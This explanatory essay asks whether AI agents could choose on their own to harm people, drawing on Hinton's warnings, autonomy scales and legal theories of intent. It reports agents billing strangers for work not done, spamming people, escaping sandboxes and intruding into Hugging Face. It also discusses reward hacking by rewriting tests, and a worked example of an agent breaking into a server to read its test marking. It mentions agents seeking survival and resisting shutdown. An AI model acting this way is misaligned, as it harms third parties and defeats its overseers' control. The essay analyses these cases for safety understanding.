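# Could AI systems decide on their own to harm people, and how would that differ from misuse?

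## Hinton's warning and the terms needed to assess it

Geoffrey Hinton, a British-Canadian computer scientist, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for research on artificial neural networks, the technology behind current AI systems. Since 2023 he has warned that such systems could harm people without anyone asking them to. In an interview with the *Atlantic* on 24 September 2026, he said that even without a bad actor, an AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people". Ma (2026) reported the interview for *Fortune* in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*.

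Much of the public worry about AI is about what people will do with it, such as a fraudster cloning a voice or a cult designing a virus with a chatbot's help. This is misuse, meaning harm that a human intends and uses an AI system to bring about. Hinton's remark concerns autonomous harmful action, meaning a harmful action that the system selects itself and that no human instructed or intended. The difference matters in practice because screening out malicious users does not prevent harm that a system chooses on its own. But the two are easy to confuse, as Hinton himself did when he started. If an AI system breaks into a company's computers, an outsider cannot tell from the break-in alone whether somebody directed it to.

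### How Hinton has put the worry since 2023

Hinton left Google in May 2023, aged 75, after ten years there. He later told Zhao that he had always planned to retire at 75, and that he timed the announcement so that he could speak freely to the *New York Times* (Zhao, 2025, *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*). Press accounts often say instead that he quit in protest.

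In those first interviews, Hinton's main concern was misuse. He said it was hard to see how anyone could keep bad actors from using AI for bad things. Pressed for details, he described a "nightmare scenario" in which someone like Vladimir Putin decides to give robots the ability to create their own subgoals, and the robots eventually adopt the aim of getting more power (Taylor, 2023, *'The Godfather of A.I.' warns of 'nightmare scenario'*).

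That story combines two dangers, Putin's ill will and the robots' pursuit of power. The second does not depend on the first. If robots that can set their own subgoals tend to choose gaining power as one, they will do so regardless of who gave them that ability or why.

Within days, Hinton had dropped Putin from his warning. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* reports that, at a conference two days after the *Times* article, he worried only that "someone will wire into them" the ability to create subgoals, and added that some versions of ChatGPT could already do it. Bennett and Cuevas's *Godfather of AI discusses dangers the developing technologies pose to society* is the transcript of a television interview on 5 May, in which Hinton described a person who means no harm. This person gives an AI "a perfectly reasonable goal" and lets it create subgoals,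 much as a traveller who wants to reach the airport adopts the subgoal of finding a taxi. The AI then notices that one subgoal, gaining more control, makes every other goal easier to reach. When Bennett asked whether this would not require sentience, Hinton asked him not to confuse the two issues.

Hinton still included bad actors in his account that week. When asked whether the problem was the technology or the people behind it, he said it was the combination, and pointed to defence departments that don't want to build in kindness to everyone. But here bad actors make the problem harder to solve rather than causing it.

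By the time of the Nobel ceremonies, Hinton was explicitly separating the two dangers. In *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), recorded in Stockholm on 6 December, he distinguished "very urgent" short-term risks, in which people are still in charge but misuse AI, from the longer-term risk of AI taking over. The short-term risks he listed included lost jobs, fake election videos, cyber-attacks, engineered viruses and biased parole decisions. Four days later, in *Banquet speech* (2024), he added weapons that "decide by themselves who to kill or maim" to the short-term risks.

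A weapon that picks its own targets is autonomous in an obvious sense, but the harm still starts with a human purpose, because the government that builds and launches it aims to kill. The rest of the list fits misuse less neatly. An employer who replaces staff with software, or a parole board that relies on a biased model, usually does not aim to harm anyone. Hinton needs the word "mainly" when he says the short-term risks are mainly misuse, because plenty of harm from AI comes from carelessness or indifference, which is neither misuse as defined above nor a machine choosing to hurt someone.

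He repeated the division in June 2025 on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*. In the transcript from The Singju Post (2025), he speaks of "two completely different kinds of risk" and says that misuse accounts for most of the risks and all of the short-term ones. He explained that he talks mainly about the other kind because so many people ask whether it is real. In December he told Zhao again that the risks from misuse are "more urgent". He thinks the public already understands misuse but has not grasped the risk from autonomous AI, so the time he spends on autonomous AI is a poor guide to how urgent he considers it.

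In August 2025, at a conference in Las Vegas, he added a motive. Rogelberg (2025), in *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models*, quoted him as saying that smart AI systems will quickly develop two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control. Only control had figured in the interviews of May 2023. Survival matters to the argument because it sets a system against anybody who might want to switch it off, including a well-meaning owner. (The same talk contained his proposal to give AI "maternal instincts" towards people.)

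The following May, at a company event in New York, Hinton shifted his emphasis from what AI might do to what kind of thing companies are making. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings*, reported his view that a race to build the most capable system will produce "beings" that are not nice to people, since hardly anyone is trying to make them care. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied within days that nobody is creating beings. According to Marcus, language models are interactive fiction, trained to predict what real beings would say. If he is right, a word like "want" may not apply to the systems Hinton is warning about.

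Senator Bernie Sanders called a private, bipartisan briefing on AI dangers for 16 September 2026 with Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and the researcher Ajeya Cotra, as Stan (2026) announced beforehand in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. After the briefing, Hinton told reporters that Congress might have one year left to impose safety measures. In the *Atlantic* interview eight days later, he returned to the example of Putin. He said a man like Putin could give an AI nefarious goals, but the trouble was that an AI might arrive at such goals without him. Ma also quotes his premise that the main concern of these systems at present is achieving whatever goal somebody gives them, not human well-being. Hinton could now cite events as well as hypotheticals, chiefly the July intrusion by AI agents into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers.

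In November, Hinton told Channel 4 News that there was "a significant chance" of AI exterminating humanity. Kennedy (2026) reports in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming* that Hinton thinks the danger would arise if a superintelligent AI "saw us as an obstacle to getting what it wanted".

On the podcast, Hinton put the chance that AI wipes people out at 10 to 20 per cent, but said the figure was "just gut". In Stockholm he called people crazy if they were sure that all would be well or sure of a takeover. He knows as much as anyone about how neural networks learn, but there is no record of past takeovers from which he or anyone else could calculate a frequency. His expertise is a reason to consider his argument, but it cannot replace that argument.

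### From a language model to an agent

The systems that Hinton has in mind are built around language models. A language model is a neural network, which is in effect a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training program, not a person, sets the weights. The program takes a stretch of text, has the network assign a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to fragments of words), and compares the result with the word that came next. The penalty for a poor guess is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right word.

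Hinton uses the words "fish and" on the podcast to explain how a human listener learns, and the same example illustrates how the network learns. If the next word is "chips" and the network gave it a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 0.1. If the next word is "cucumber" and the network gave it a probability of 0.001, the penalty is about 6.9. The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller, so a surprising word changes the network more than a predictable one. The program repeats this over an enormous amount of text.

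People write the program that does the learning, but they do not write what the network learns. In *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, Hinton stressed that the finished system has drawn its structure from the data and that its makers do not know exactly how it will work. An engineer can read an ordinary program's code to see what each line is for, but a trained network has only weights, and working out what several billion of them are for is a research problem.

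After this first stage, a network continues text but isn't necessarily useful, so developers train it further. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that the researcher Paul Christiano helped to create at OpenAI, people rate the model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. For programming and mathematics, developers also score answers automatically, for example by checking whether code passes its tests.

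Either way, training strengthens whatever earns the score. Usually that is good work, but sometimes a shortcut also earns it. A model that has to make a program pass its tests can repair the program, or it can rewrite the tests. Rewriting the tests is an example of what researchers call reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task's measure of success without doing what the task was meant to achieve. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Hinton said that a system may produce answers people like without pursuing the goals they intended (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). Misalignment is this mismatch between what a system pursues and what the people in charge of it want it to pursue. More intelligence does not remove the mismatch by itself, because, as Hinton put it, being intelligent and "wanting what we want" are very different things.

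The model described so far only produces text. It becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools and leave it to take many steps towards a goal. The model writes a command, say to search a folder or send an email. Ordinary software carries out the command and returns the result as text, which the model uses to write the next command. This loop runs until the task is done or someone stops it, which may take minutes or days. Hinton gave Zhao a looser definition, in which an agent is something that can actually do things in the world, including on the internet, for instance by buying things with its user's credit card. He considers such systems "a lot more worrisome" than those that merely make suggestions.

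Current models usually write out some reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act or answer. An agent's plans often appear there, including its subgoals, which are aims it adopts because they help it reach another aim. For example, an agent told to fix a failing website may write that it has to find the error log and that it needs a password to read the log. Finding the log and getting the password are both subgoals, and the user asked for neither. In 2023 Hinton feared that someone would "wire in" the ability to derive subgoals. In 2026 companies sell agents with this ability, because an agent without it would be of little use. Which subgoals agents derive, and how far they will go to achieve them, is still in dispute.

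Deployment means putting a trained model to work on real tasks, whether for paying customers or inside the company that made it. A deployed agent acts on behalf of one or more principals: the developer that trained it, the business that deploys it, and the user who gives it a task. These can be three different parties, as when an airline runs a booking agent on another company's model. The passenger may want a refund, while the airline would rather issue a voucher and the developer wants the agent to be honest with both. "What its principals want" is therefore not a single standard, and an agent may look misaligned to one principal because it is obeying another.

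Developers test agents in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep the agent away from outside systems. Inside one, an agent can attack a dummy server or delete a dummy database without hurting anyone. This protection works only if the sandbox contains the agent, and Ma wrote soon after disclosures that agents had got out.

### What the claim asserts

With these terms in hand, Hinton's one sentence comes apart into several claims, and a reader could accept some and reject others.

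He says that an AI may "derive" subgoals, which raises the question of which choices the system would make for itself. The agent looking for a password chose a step toward a goal that its user had set. It would have more autonomy if it chose to ignore a prohibition in pursuing that goal, and more still if it chose the goal itself.

Hinton says an AI system's subgoals may cause it to "want" something. Marcus would reject that word. Hinton wishes to leave sentience out of the discussion, so he needs another way to explain what it takes for a machine to intend harm rather than merely cause it.

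Hinton says AI systems can decide to harm people without a bad actor being involved. It is clear that there is no bad actor when the user is blameless, but less clear when a user gives a reckless order, or when a company tells an agent to attack one computer and it attacks another. Assessing his claim therefore requires a definition of where misuse ends.

Hinton's inference starts with an example as ordinary as taking a taxi to the airport and ends with an AI getting rid of people. In between, the AI has a goal, seeks control as a subgoal, and finds people in the way. His "may" leaves open whether each step is likely or merely possible.

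Lastly, his claim is about the future, but researchers and companies have already observed how existing agents behave. Have any of these agents chosen a harmful action that nobody asked for? If so, did it happen in a test designed to elicit such behavior or in real use?

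## What autonomy means for a deployed AI system

We can say that an agent chose a harmful action only if we know how much its principals left it to decide. An agent can decide four kinds of things for itself: how to carry out a step, which means to use, which subgoals to adopt, and which final goals to pursue. People use "autonomous" for all four, but a system can have a lot of autonomy in one and none in another.

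### One agent, four kinds of choice

Suppose a manager gives an agent access to a company's accounts and email and tells it to cut costs.

If the manager lists eleven unused software licences to cancel, the manager has already made every decision that matters to anyone else. The agent only works out how to cancel them. It finds the cancellation page, gets past a login error and tries again when the site times out.

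If the manager asks instead for a ten per cent cut by the end of the quarter, the agent also chooses how to make the cut. It might renegotiate the phone contract, or it might stop paying for fire-alarm inspections, which would save money but make the office unsafe. The agent's choice can therefore cause harm that the manager never asked for, even though the manager set an ordinary goal.

The agent settles more when it adopts a subgoal, because it then has to find means to that as well. Say a purchasing officer keeps reversing the agent's cancellations. The agent may conclude that it cannot reach the target while she has access to the accounts, and so adopt the aim of locking her out. It now has a reason to look for an administrator's password, and to keep looking when the first attempt fails. (The line between a means and a subgoal is blurry, since anything that takes twenty steps is a bit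 of both.)

A final end is something a system pursues for its own sake. The agent would have chosen one if it dropped the cost target and worked to enlarge its own computing budget for no further purpose. One way to tell a subgoal from a final end is to withdraw the original instruction. If the agent wanted the officer locked out only to meet the target, it has no reason to continue once the manager calls off the cost-cutting. If it does continue, either it pursues the lockout for its own sake or it has failed to take in the new instruction, and one observation is not enough to tell which.

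Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a real trial with a similar instruction. The company gave each of seven models $300 and an unlocked computer, told them to "make as much money as possible" and ran them for 72 hours. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked them. It then switched to sending invoices and billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an online forum and spammed them. Almost every agent spent most of its time idle, one for over 40 hours in a row, and the seven together earned nothing.

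Bottleneck Labs, which voided the invoices at once, had set the goal, but Qwen chose how to pursue it. Seven agents given such a blunt instruction are poor evidence of how often an agent in an ordinary job would do the same, but the trial is a clear case of an agent choosing a dishonest method to reach a goal that a human gave it.

### Two published schemes

Engineers graded automation long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. The car industry has its own levels for self-driving.

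*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers have designed it to run without involving its user. The paper names each of its five levels after the role that remains for the user.

| Level | User's role | The cost-cutting agent at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The manager plans and decides, and the agent helps on request |
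| 2 | Collaborator | Manager and agent share the planning and the work, and the manager can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and acts, and asks the manager for preferences and advice |
| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the manager only when it is stuck or needs a sign-off |
| 5 | Observer | The manager can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch |

The same model can run at any of these levels, which is why Feng and colleagues call autonomy a design decision. They distinguish it from capability and agency. Capability is how well the agent performs, and agency is its capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends partly on its tools. An agent that runs all day in the background with only a calculator has high autonomy and low agency. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adds that an action's reversibility does not depend on who authorised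 it. Requiring the manager to approve every cancellation reduces the agent's autonomy but does not make a lapsed insurance policy easier to restore.

The levels describe an agent's design, so they measure the autonomy that people grant it. Suppose the developer built the cost-cutting agent to ask before it changes anyone's access, but it finds a way to lock out the purchasing officer without asking. It is still a level 4 agent by design. Feng and colleagues touch on this when they ask how to stop a misaligned agent from gradually persuading an inattentive user to approve risky actions, but their scale doesn't cover autonomy that an agent takes without permission.

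The proposed test also has a problem, because it measures how much help an agent needs, which is closer to capability than to design, and the scheme depends on separating the two. An evaluator first runs the agent alone, then adds increasing help from a user until the agent's success rate passes a threshold. The evaluator assigns the level according to how much help the agent needed, and an agent that succeeds alone counts as level 5.

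In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) grade AI agents from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction or control. Efficacy depends on both how much an agent can change and whether it acts in a simulation, through human intermediaries or directly on the physical world. Goal complexity is how far the agent can break a goal into subgoals and balance them. Generality is the range of tasks it can handle.

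The separate scores are useful because systems with equal autonomy can differ on the other measures. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model equipped with tools, both score 3 for autonomy. But AlphaGo scores 1 for efficacy and 2 for goal complexity, while Claude scores 3 and 4. A Waymo driverless car scores 4 on all three, although the passenger still chooses where to go.

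Of the two schemes, only Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's has a grade for a system that sets its own goals. At the top level of goal complexity, an agent can generate new goal structures without limit and also interpret vague instructions. None of the four systems they profile reaches it. These two abilities should be graded separately, because any useful agent has to work out what "cut costs" means, and doing so does not give it a new purpose.

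*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such schemes, repeats a 2025 finding that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. Whether that is true depends on the scale used. On Feng's scale, a company that leaves an agent alone on a computer for three days, with only logs and an off-switch for oversight, has built a level 5 agent, however badly it performs.

### How long agents work unaided

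METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes a "time horizon" for each model. METR times human experts on a set of mostly software tasks, fits a curve to the model's success rate as the tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures task difficulty, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. People often misread this well-known figure as how long a model can work on its own.

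The horizon is also increasingly hard to measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts it at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Since May, METR has warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours. In November, its researchers still reported that capabilities were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

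Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long the company's coding agent, Claude Code, worked before it finished, asked something or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds, but the longest stretches (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. They didn't jump when new models came out, so Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause and that users were probably also learning to trust the tool. New users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent for users who had completed 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted more often, having moved from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in.

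Those figures cover one product and stop early in the year. By mid-August, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents in the company's research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. People still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. In November OpenAI reported that its agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own but failed three quarters of the complex coding tasks in one area (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026).

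AI agents can run for much longer when software can check their work. Later in 2026 Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of Claude agents had written over 11 days. Humans contributed to the mathematics only through occasional instructions, such as to get a particular theorem done soon. The agents proved 29,500 intermediate theorems, choosing which to attempt next from a shared map of what remained. They had wide freedom over methods and subgoals, but the final goal remained the one a researcher had set at the start.

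### Why a weapon that picks its targets still serves a human aim

Military usage is similar, though the stakes are much higher. Under the 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, a weapon counts as autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can pick and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in DefenseScoop, 2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the 2012 version had said "human operator", though an operator under the directive is still a person.

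The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) uses nearly the same definition, but refers to "human intervention" rather than intervention by an operator. It adds that such a weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a general "target profile", so the user does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike.

Both definitions concern what happens between activation and the strike. For example, a commander might decide to destroy enemy radars in a certain area and launch a weapon that searches for signals matching a pattern encoded by engineers. Article 36 (2019), a British campaign group, describes this as a human decision to attack, carried out through sensors and algorithms. The weapon picks which radar to hit, a detail that the commander left open. Some air-defence systems also pick targets, using simple rule-based software,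 and few people would say those systems have aims of their own.

Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that US policy does not require a person to approve each strike. The goal still comes from a human commander. If the weapon hits a civilian transmitter whose signal resembles the intended target's, it has carried out the commander's goal badly, with terrible results, but it has not adopted a different goal. People also set the goal in a hacking campaign when they choose the victims and an AI system carries out most of the attack.

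So the weapon has a good deal of autonomy in carrying out its task and very little in anything else. The cost-cutting agent cannot fire a missile, but it has far more room to do something nobody had in mind. A weapon would fit Hinton's worry if, for example, it jammed its own operator's radio to block a recall order.

### Self-government and the objection from designed ends

Philosophers use "autonomy" in a more demanding sense, close to the word's Greek roots, which mean "self" and "law". Immanuel Kant, in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), held that a will is autonomous when it follows a law that it gives itself through reason. A will directed by anything else, including its own appetites, is heteronomous. By this standard, a lot of human behaviour is not autonomous, and neither is an agent that cuts costs because a manager told it to.

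Harry Frankfurt set a different test in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). He argued that free will requires acting on desires that one endorses, since people also have desires about which of their desires should move them. Frankfurt compares two drug addicts. One takes the drug while wishing his craving did not move him. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has no view about which desire should move him and follows the stronger urge. A language model can write a paragraph endorsing its aims, but that passes Frankfurt's test only if the model has desires to endorse.

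Some people conclude that no trained system could be autonomous in any sense that matters. They reason that developers chose the data, the scoring and the training method, so humans gave the system whatever goals it pursues and it never chose them. On this view, the developers are responsible for any harm it does.

One reply is that humans' ends also come from outside them, from genes, parents and the accidents of time and place. If that stops an end from being one's own, then nobody has ends of their own. The objector can answer that being designed differs from being caused, because a designer has a purpose. Two well-known thought experiments test whether that difference matters.

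Derk Pereboom describes four cases in *Living without Free Will* (2001). In each, a man named Plum deliberates, then murders a woman named White for selfish reasons, and endorses the desire he acts on. In the first case, neuroscientists directly manipulate his reasoning. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly. In the third, his family and community trained him to reason that way as a child. In the fourth, he is an ordinary person in a world where earlier causes determine everything. Most people excuse Plum in the first case. Pereboom argues that no difference between one case and the next is big enough to make Plum deserve blame, so he doesn't deserve it in the fourth case either.

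Alfred Mele, in *Free Will and Luck* (2006), imagines a goddess who assembles a human zygote atom by atom because she has worked out that the resulting man, Ernie, will perform a certain act thirty years later. Ernie grows up thoughtful and self-controlled, and performs the act. If her planning makes him unfree, it is hard to see why an ordinary man with the same make-up, in the same deterministic world, would be any freer. Mele presents this as a serious challenge to the view that free will is compatible with determinism, but does not endorse the conclusion. Michael McKenna reverses Pereboom's argument, reasoning that if ordinary Plum is responsible, then so is manipulated Plum.

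On either reading, design alone does not separate machines from people. Pereboom concludes that neither has free will, while McKenna's reply allows that a designed being could have it. The objection therefore needs a relevant difference between a designed origin and an ordinary one. Mele suggests one in his earlier book *Autonomous Agents* (1995), where brainwashers replace a professor's values overnight. He argues that her new values are not properly hers because the process bypassed her capacity to weigh and revise what she cares about. But his argument is about replacing values that someone already has, and a network has none at the start of training.

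The objection also overestimates how much developers foresee. The goddess knew what Ernie would do and made him for that purpose, whereas developers run a training process and find out afterwards, often incompletely, what it produced. If a system ends up pursuing an aim its developers never wanted, they caused that aim but did not choose it. In this respect, the system is less like Ernie than like a child who turns out differently from what the parents hoped.

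The dispute matters a great deal for blame but much less for Hinton's warning, which is about what AI systems will do. White dies in all four of Pereboom's cases, and Pereboom would let the state detain dangerous people whether or not they deserve it, on the same grounds that it quarantines carriers of a disease.

In Hinton's account, a person supplies the goal, and the trouble comes from the subgoals the system derives from it. The system needs enough autonomy to choose means and adopt subgoals that nobody picked for it, but it does not need free will or even a final goal of its own. Qwen 3.8 already had enough autonomy of this kind to bill strangers, and the agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem used it to set themselves thousands of harmless subgoals.

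## What it means to intend a harm

An agent can choose a harmful action without meaning any harm. Suppose the cost-cutting agent stops paying for fire-alarm inspections and someone later dies in a fire. The agent may have wanted the death, known it would happen, ignored a risk of it, or never considered it. Criminal courts have to draw these distinctions about people without observing their thoughts directly, so the courts' categories are a sensible starting point for machines.

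### How criminal law grades fault

*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) collects categories of intent from English law and from the Model Penal Code, a template that many American states have partly adopted. The most serious is direct intent, where a person acts in order to bring about a result. The person need not like the result; a patient who books a tooth extraction intends it, even if they dread it. A person also directly intends a result that is only a means to something else. In a 1960 case, an English court held that a man who bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption had still intended to corrupt a public official. The result can also be unlikely. If an assassin fires from so far away that he will probably miss, but hits his target, he still intended to kill.

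Oblique intent covers results that a person does not aim at but knows will follow. In the standard example, the owner of an aircraft puts a bomb on board to collect the insurance. He would be happy if the passengers all survived. Since *R v Woollin*, English judges have directed juries that they may still find intent in such a case if the deaths were virtually certain and the defendant realised it. The Model Penal Code has a similar category, acting "knowingly", for someone who is aware that a result is practically certain.

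If the bomb has only a 1.5 per cent chance of going off, nobody's death is virtually certain when the owner plants it, which makes his intent harder to establish. Ashton therefore follows a revised wording from the Law Commission, the body that proposes reforms to English law. Under that wording, the test is what would happen if the plan succeeded. The owner gets his money only if the plane blows up, which would kill the passengers, so he obliquely intends their deaths.

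A person who knowingly takes an unjustifiable risk is reckless, and a person who fails to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed is negligent. Both depend on an outside standard of what is reasonable, and nobody has settled whether to compare a machine with a reasonable person or a reasonable machine. Scale also matters more for software than for people. An agent that takes a 0.5 per cent risk of harm a thousand times has a 99 per cent chance of causing harm at least once.

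The agent that cancelled the inspections almost certainly did not directly intend a death, because a death would not have saved any money. It was reckless if it knew that untested alarms sometimes fail and went ahead without good reason, and negligent if it should have known. (No court can convict it of anything, since AI systems are not legal persons. The grades serve here only to describe what happened.)

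### Intentions as parts of plans

The philosopher Michael Bratman, in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), distinguished intending something from wanting it. A person can want to be in Los Angeles tomorrow and also want to be in Shenzhen, but cannot sensibly intend both. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes the difference as one of commitment. Someone who has formed an intention stops reconsidering every option and keeps to those that fit the plan. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) lists other consequences of having an intention, such as having to work out how to achieve it and tracking whether the attempt is succeeding. But people need not intend every side effect they expect.

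Bratman illustrates the last point with two wartime bombers. One plans to bomb a school because killing the children will demoralise the enemy. The other plans to bomb a munitions factory next to a school, knowing that the children will die. Suppose each is also considering a troop movement that would alert the enemy and lead them to evacuate the school. The first bomber has a reason not to move the troops, because his plan depends on the children being there. The evacuation wouldn't affect the second bomber's plan, though he may be relieved by it.

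The same signs can appear in an agent's logs. The cost-cutting agent's repeated attempts to get an administrator's password would fit an intention to lock the purchasing officer out. If she had lost access because the agent reset a shared account for some other reason, the logs would contain no such attempts.

### Ashton's requirements

Turning this into a definition that an engineer could apply has proved difficult. According to *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), there is still no consensus on one, and a standard textbook on multi-agent systems calls the attempt "the road to hell". Ashton first requires that the agent be able to choose between actions, predict their results and prefer some results to others, and then sets twelve requirements for the definition itself.

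Several conditions for intent concern the link between the agent and the result. The agent must be aware of the result, or able to be, and must have had a real alternative. It must also act, since someone who plans to buy a lottery ticket does not yet intend to win. The action must cause the result in a way the agent foresees. A football fan in the stands cannot intend his team to win unless he believes something he does could affect whether it wins.

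Other requirements judge intent by the agent's own estimate of the facts at the time it acts. A man who plants a fake bomb that the police sold him as real intends an explosion, even though none was possible. Intent therefore does not depend on success, and even an unlikely result can be intended. The remaining requirements are that necessary means count as directly intended, that side effects can count as obliquely intended, and that intending a future result takes a commitment to act. Ashton notes that commitment may be easier to establish in software than in people, because a deployed program with a fixed policy will follow that policy in any given circumstances.

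Ashton's own definition of direct intent is less satisfactory. Under it, an agent directly intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, could observe the result, foresaw that its action might cause it, and aimed at it. But Ashton lets an "implicit" aim suffice, and an agent has one whenever some alternative was less likely to cause the result. Read literally, this means the aircraft owner directly intends the passengers' deaths, because leaving the bomb at home was less likely to kill them. The same is true of almost any avoidable side effect, so the clause removes the distinction between direct and oblique intent that Ashton set out to preserve. Ashton defends the clause as a fair picture of how courts infer purpose from conduct. That may be so, but a definition for machines needs to distinguish an agent's aims from the side effects of pursuing them.

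### Would the agent still have done it?

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a definition of intention. Suppose Alice waters her plants, and they grow. She would not bother to water them if they were certain to grow anyway, so she waters them intending to make them grow. In general, an agent intends an outcome *o* by doing action *a* if guaranteeing *o* under some alternative action *a′* would make *a′* at least as good for the agent.

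In symbols, let EU(*a*) be the expected utility of *a*, which is the value the agent places on each possible result, weighted by how probable it thinks that result is. Let EU(*a′* | *o* guaranteed) be the expected utility of the alternative in a world where *o* happens regardless. The agent does *a* because EU(*a*) is greater than EU(*a′*). It intends *o* if

EU(*a′* | *o* guaranteed) ≥ EU(*a*)

To "guarantee" an outcome is to set that one fact from outside, leaving its usual causes unchanged and letting its effects follow. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car, as he knew it would. If the money were certain to arrive with the garage still standing, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. But he would still want the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he does not intend to destroy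 the car.

The definition also covers subgoals. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that, to fetch coffee, acquires beans, works the espresso machine and resists being switched off. It intends each of these steps because it would skip any that was already taken care of. They prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if its decision can affect the outcome and the outcome can in turn affect something the agent values.

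The simple test fails when an agent has several reasons for acting. Alice gives to charity because she wants to help, look good to her friends and get the tax deduction, and none of these reasons would have been enough alone. If the deduction were guaranteed, she would still prefer donating to keeping her money, so the simple test implies that she did not intend to get it. Ward and colleagues therefore count a set of outcomes as intended if guaranteeing all of them would remove her preference for donating, but guaranteeing only some of them would not. The last condition excludes the charity's newsletter, which Alice also receives but which plays no part in her decision.

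Another refinement concerns circumstances. A spy sends signals to lure enemy submarines into minefields. Sometimes a signal does not get through, and a submarine picks a direction at random and runs into the mines anyway. The spy wanted that to happen but did not bring it about. The final version therefore guarantees outcomes only in particular circumstances, and again uses the smallest set that works. If π is the agent's whole policy, π′ an alternative policy, *Y* the set of outcomes and *W* the circumstances, the condition becomes

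EU(π′ | *Y* guaranteed in *W*) ≥ EU(π)

where the guarantee gives each outcome in *Y* the value it would have had under π, and no smaller *Y* or *W* would satisfy the condition.

Much of this comes from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). They too ask whether the agent would act differently if its action made no difference to the outcome, but they also require an intended outcome to be the best one the agent thinks possible. Ward and colleagues criticise this condition using the example of a recommendation algorithm that scores points for viewing time. It shows addictive videos to keep people watching. Occasionally a user falls asleep with the app running, which scores even more points and is therefore the best possible outcome. The earlier definition wrongly implies that the algorithm intends people to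 watch when they are asleep, which it cannot influence, and does not intend them to watch when its videos keep them watching.

### A worked example

This invented case resembles a real intrusion of 2026. A developer gives an agent a hard test. The agent has a 0.1 probability of passing by honest work. If it breaks into a company's server, it can read how the test is marked, which raises the probability to 0.6, but the company then has to pay for repairs. The agent values passing at 1 and everything else at 0, so its expected utility equals its probability of passing, and it chooses to break in.

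To find out what it intends, guarantee each outcome in turn and see how well honest work would then do.

| What is guaranteed | Chance of passing by honest work | Does the agent intend it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | |
| Access to the server | 0.6 | Yes, as a means |
| Knowledge of the marking | 0.6 | Yes, as a means |
| A pass | 1 | Yes, as the end |
| The company's repair costs | 0.1 | No |

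If the company gave the agent a login, or somebody emailed it the marking scheme, honest work would succeed as often as the break-in does, and the agent would have no reason to break in. Now suppose a flood wrecks the server, so the company has to pay for repairs whatever the agent does. Honest work still passes only one time in ten, so the agent would break in anyway. The repair costs are therefore not part of its reason.

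Giving the agent some concern for the company may not stop it from breaking in. Suppose it counts the repairs as a loss of 0.2. Breaking in is then worth 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, still more than the alternative's 0.1. The agent stops breaking in only when it counts the repairs as a loss of more than 0.5.

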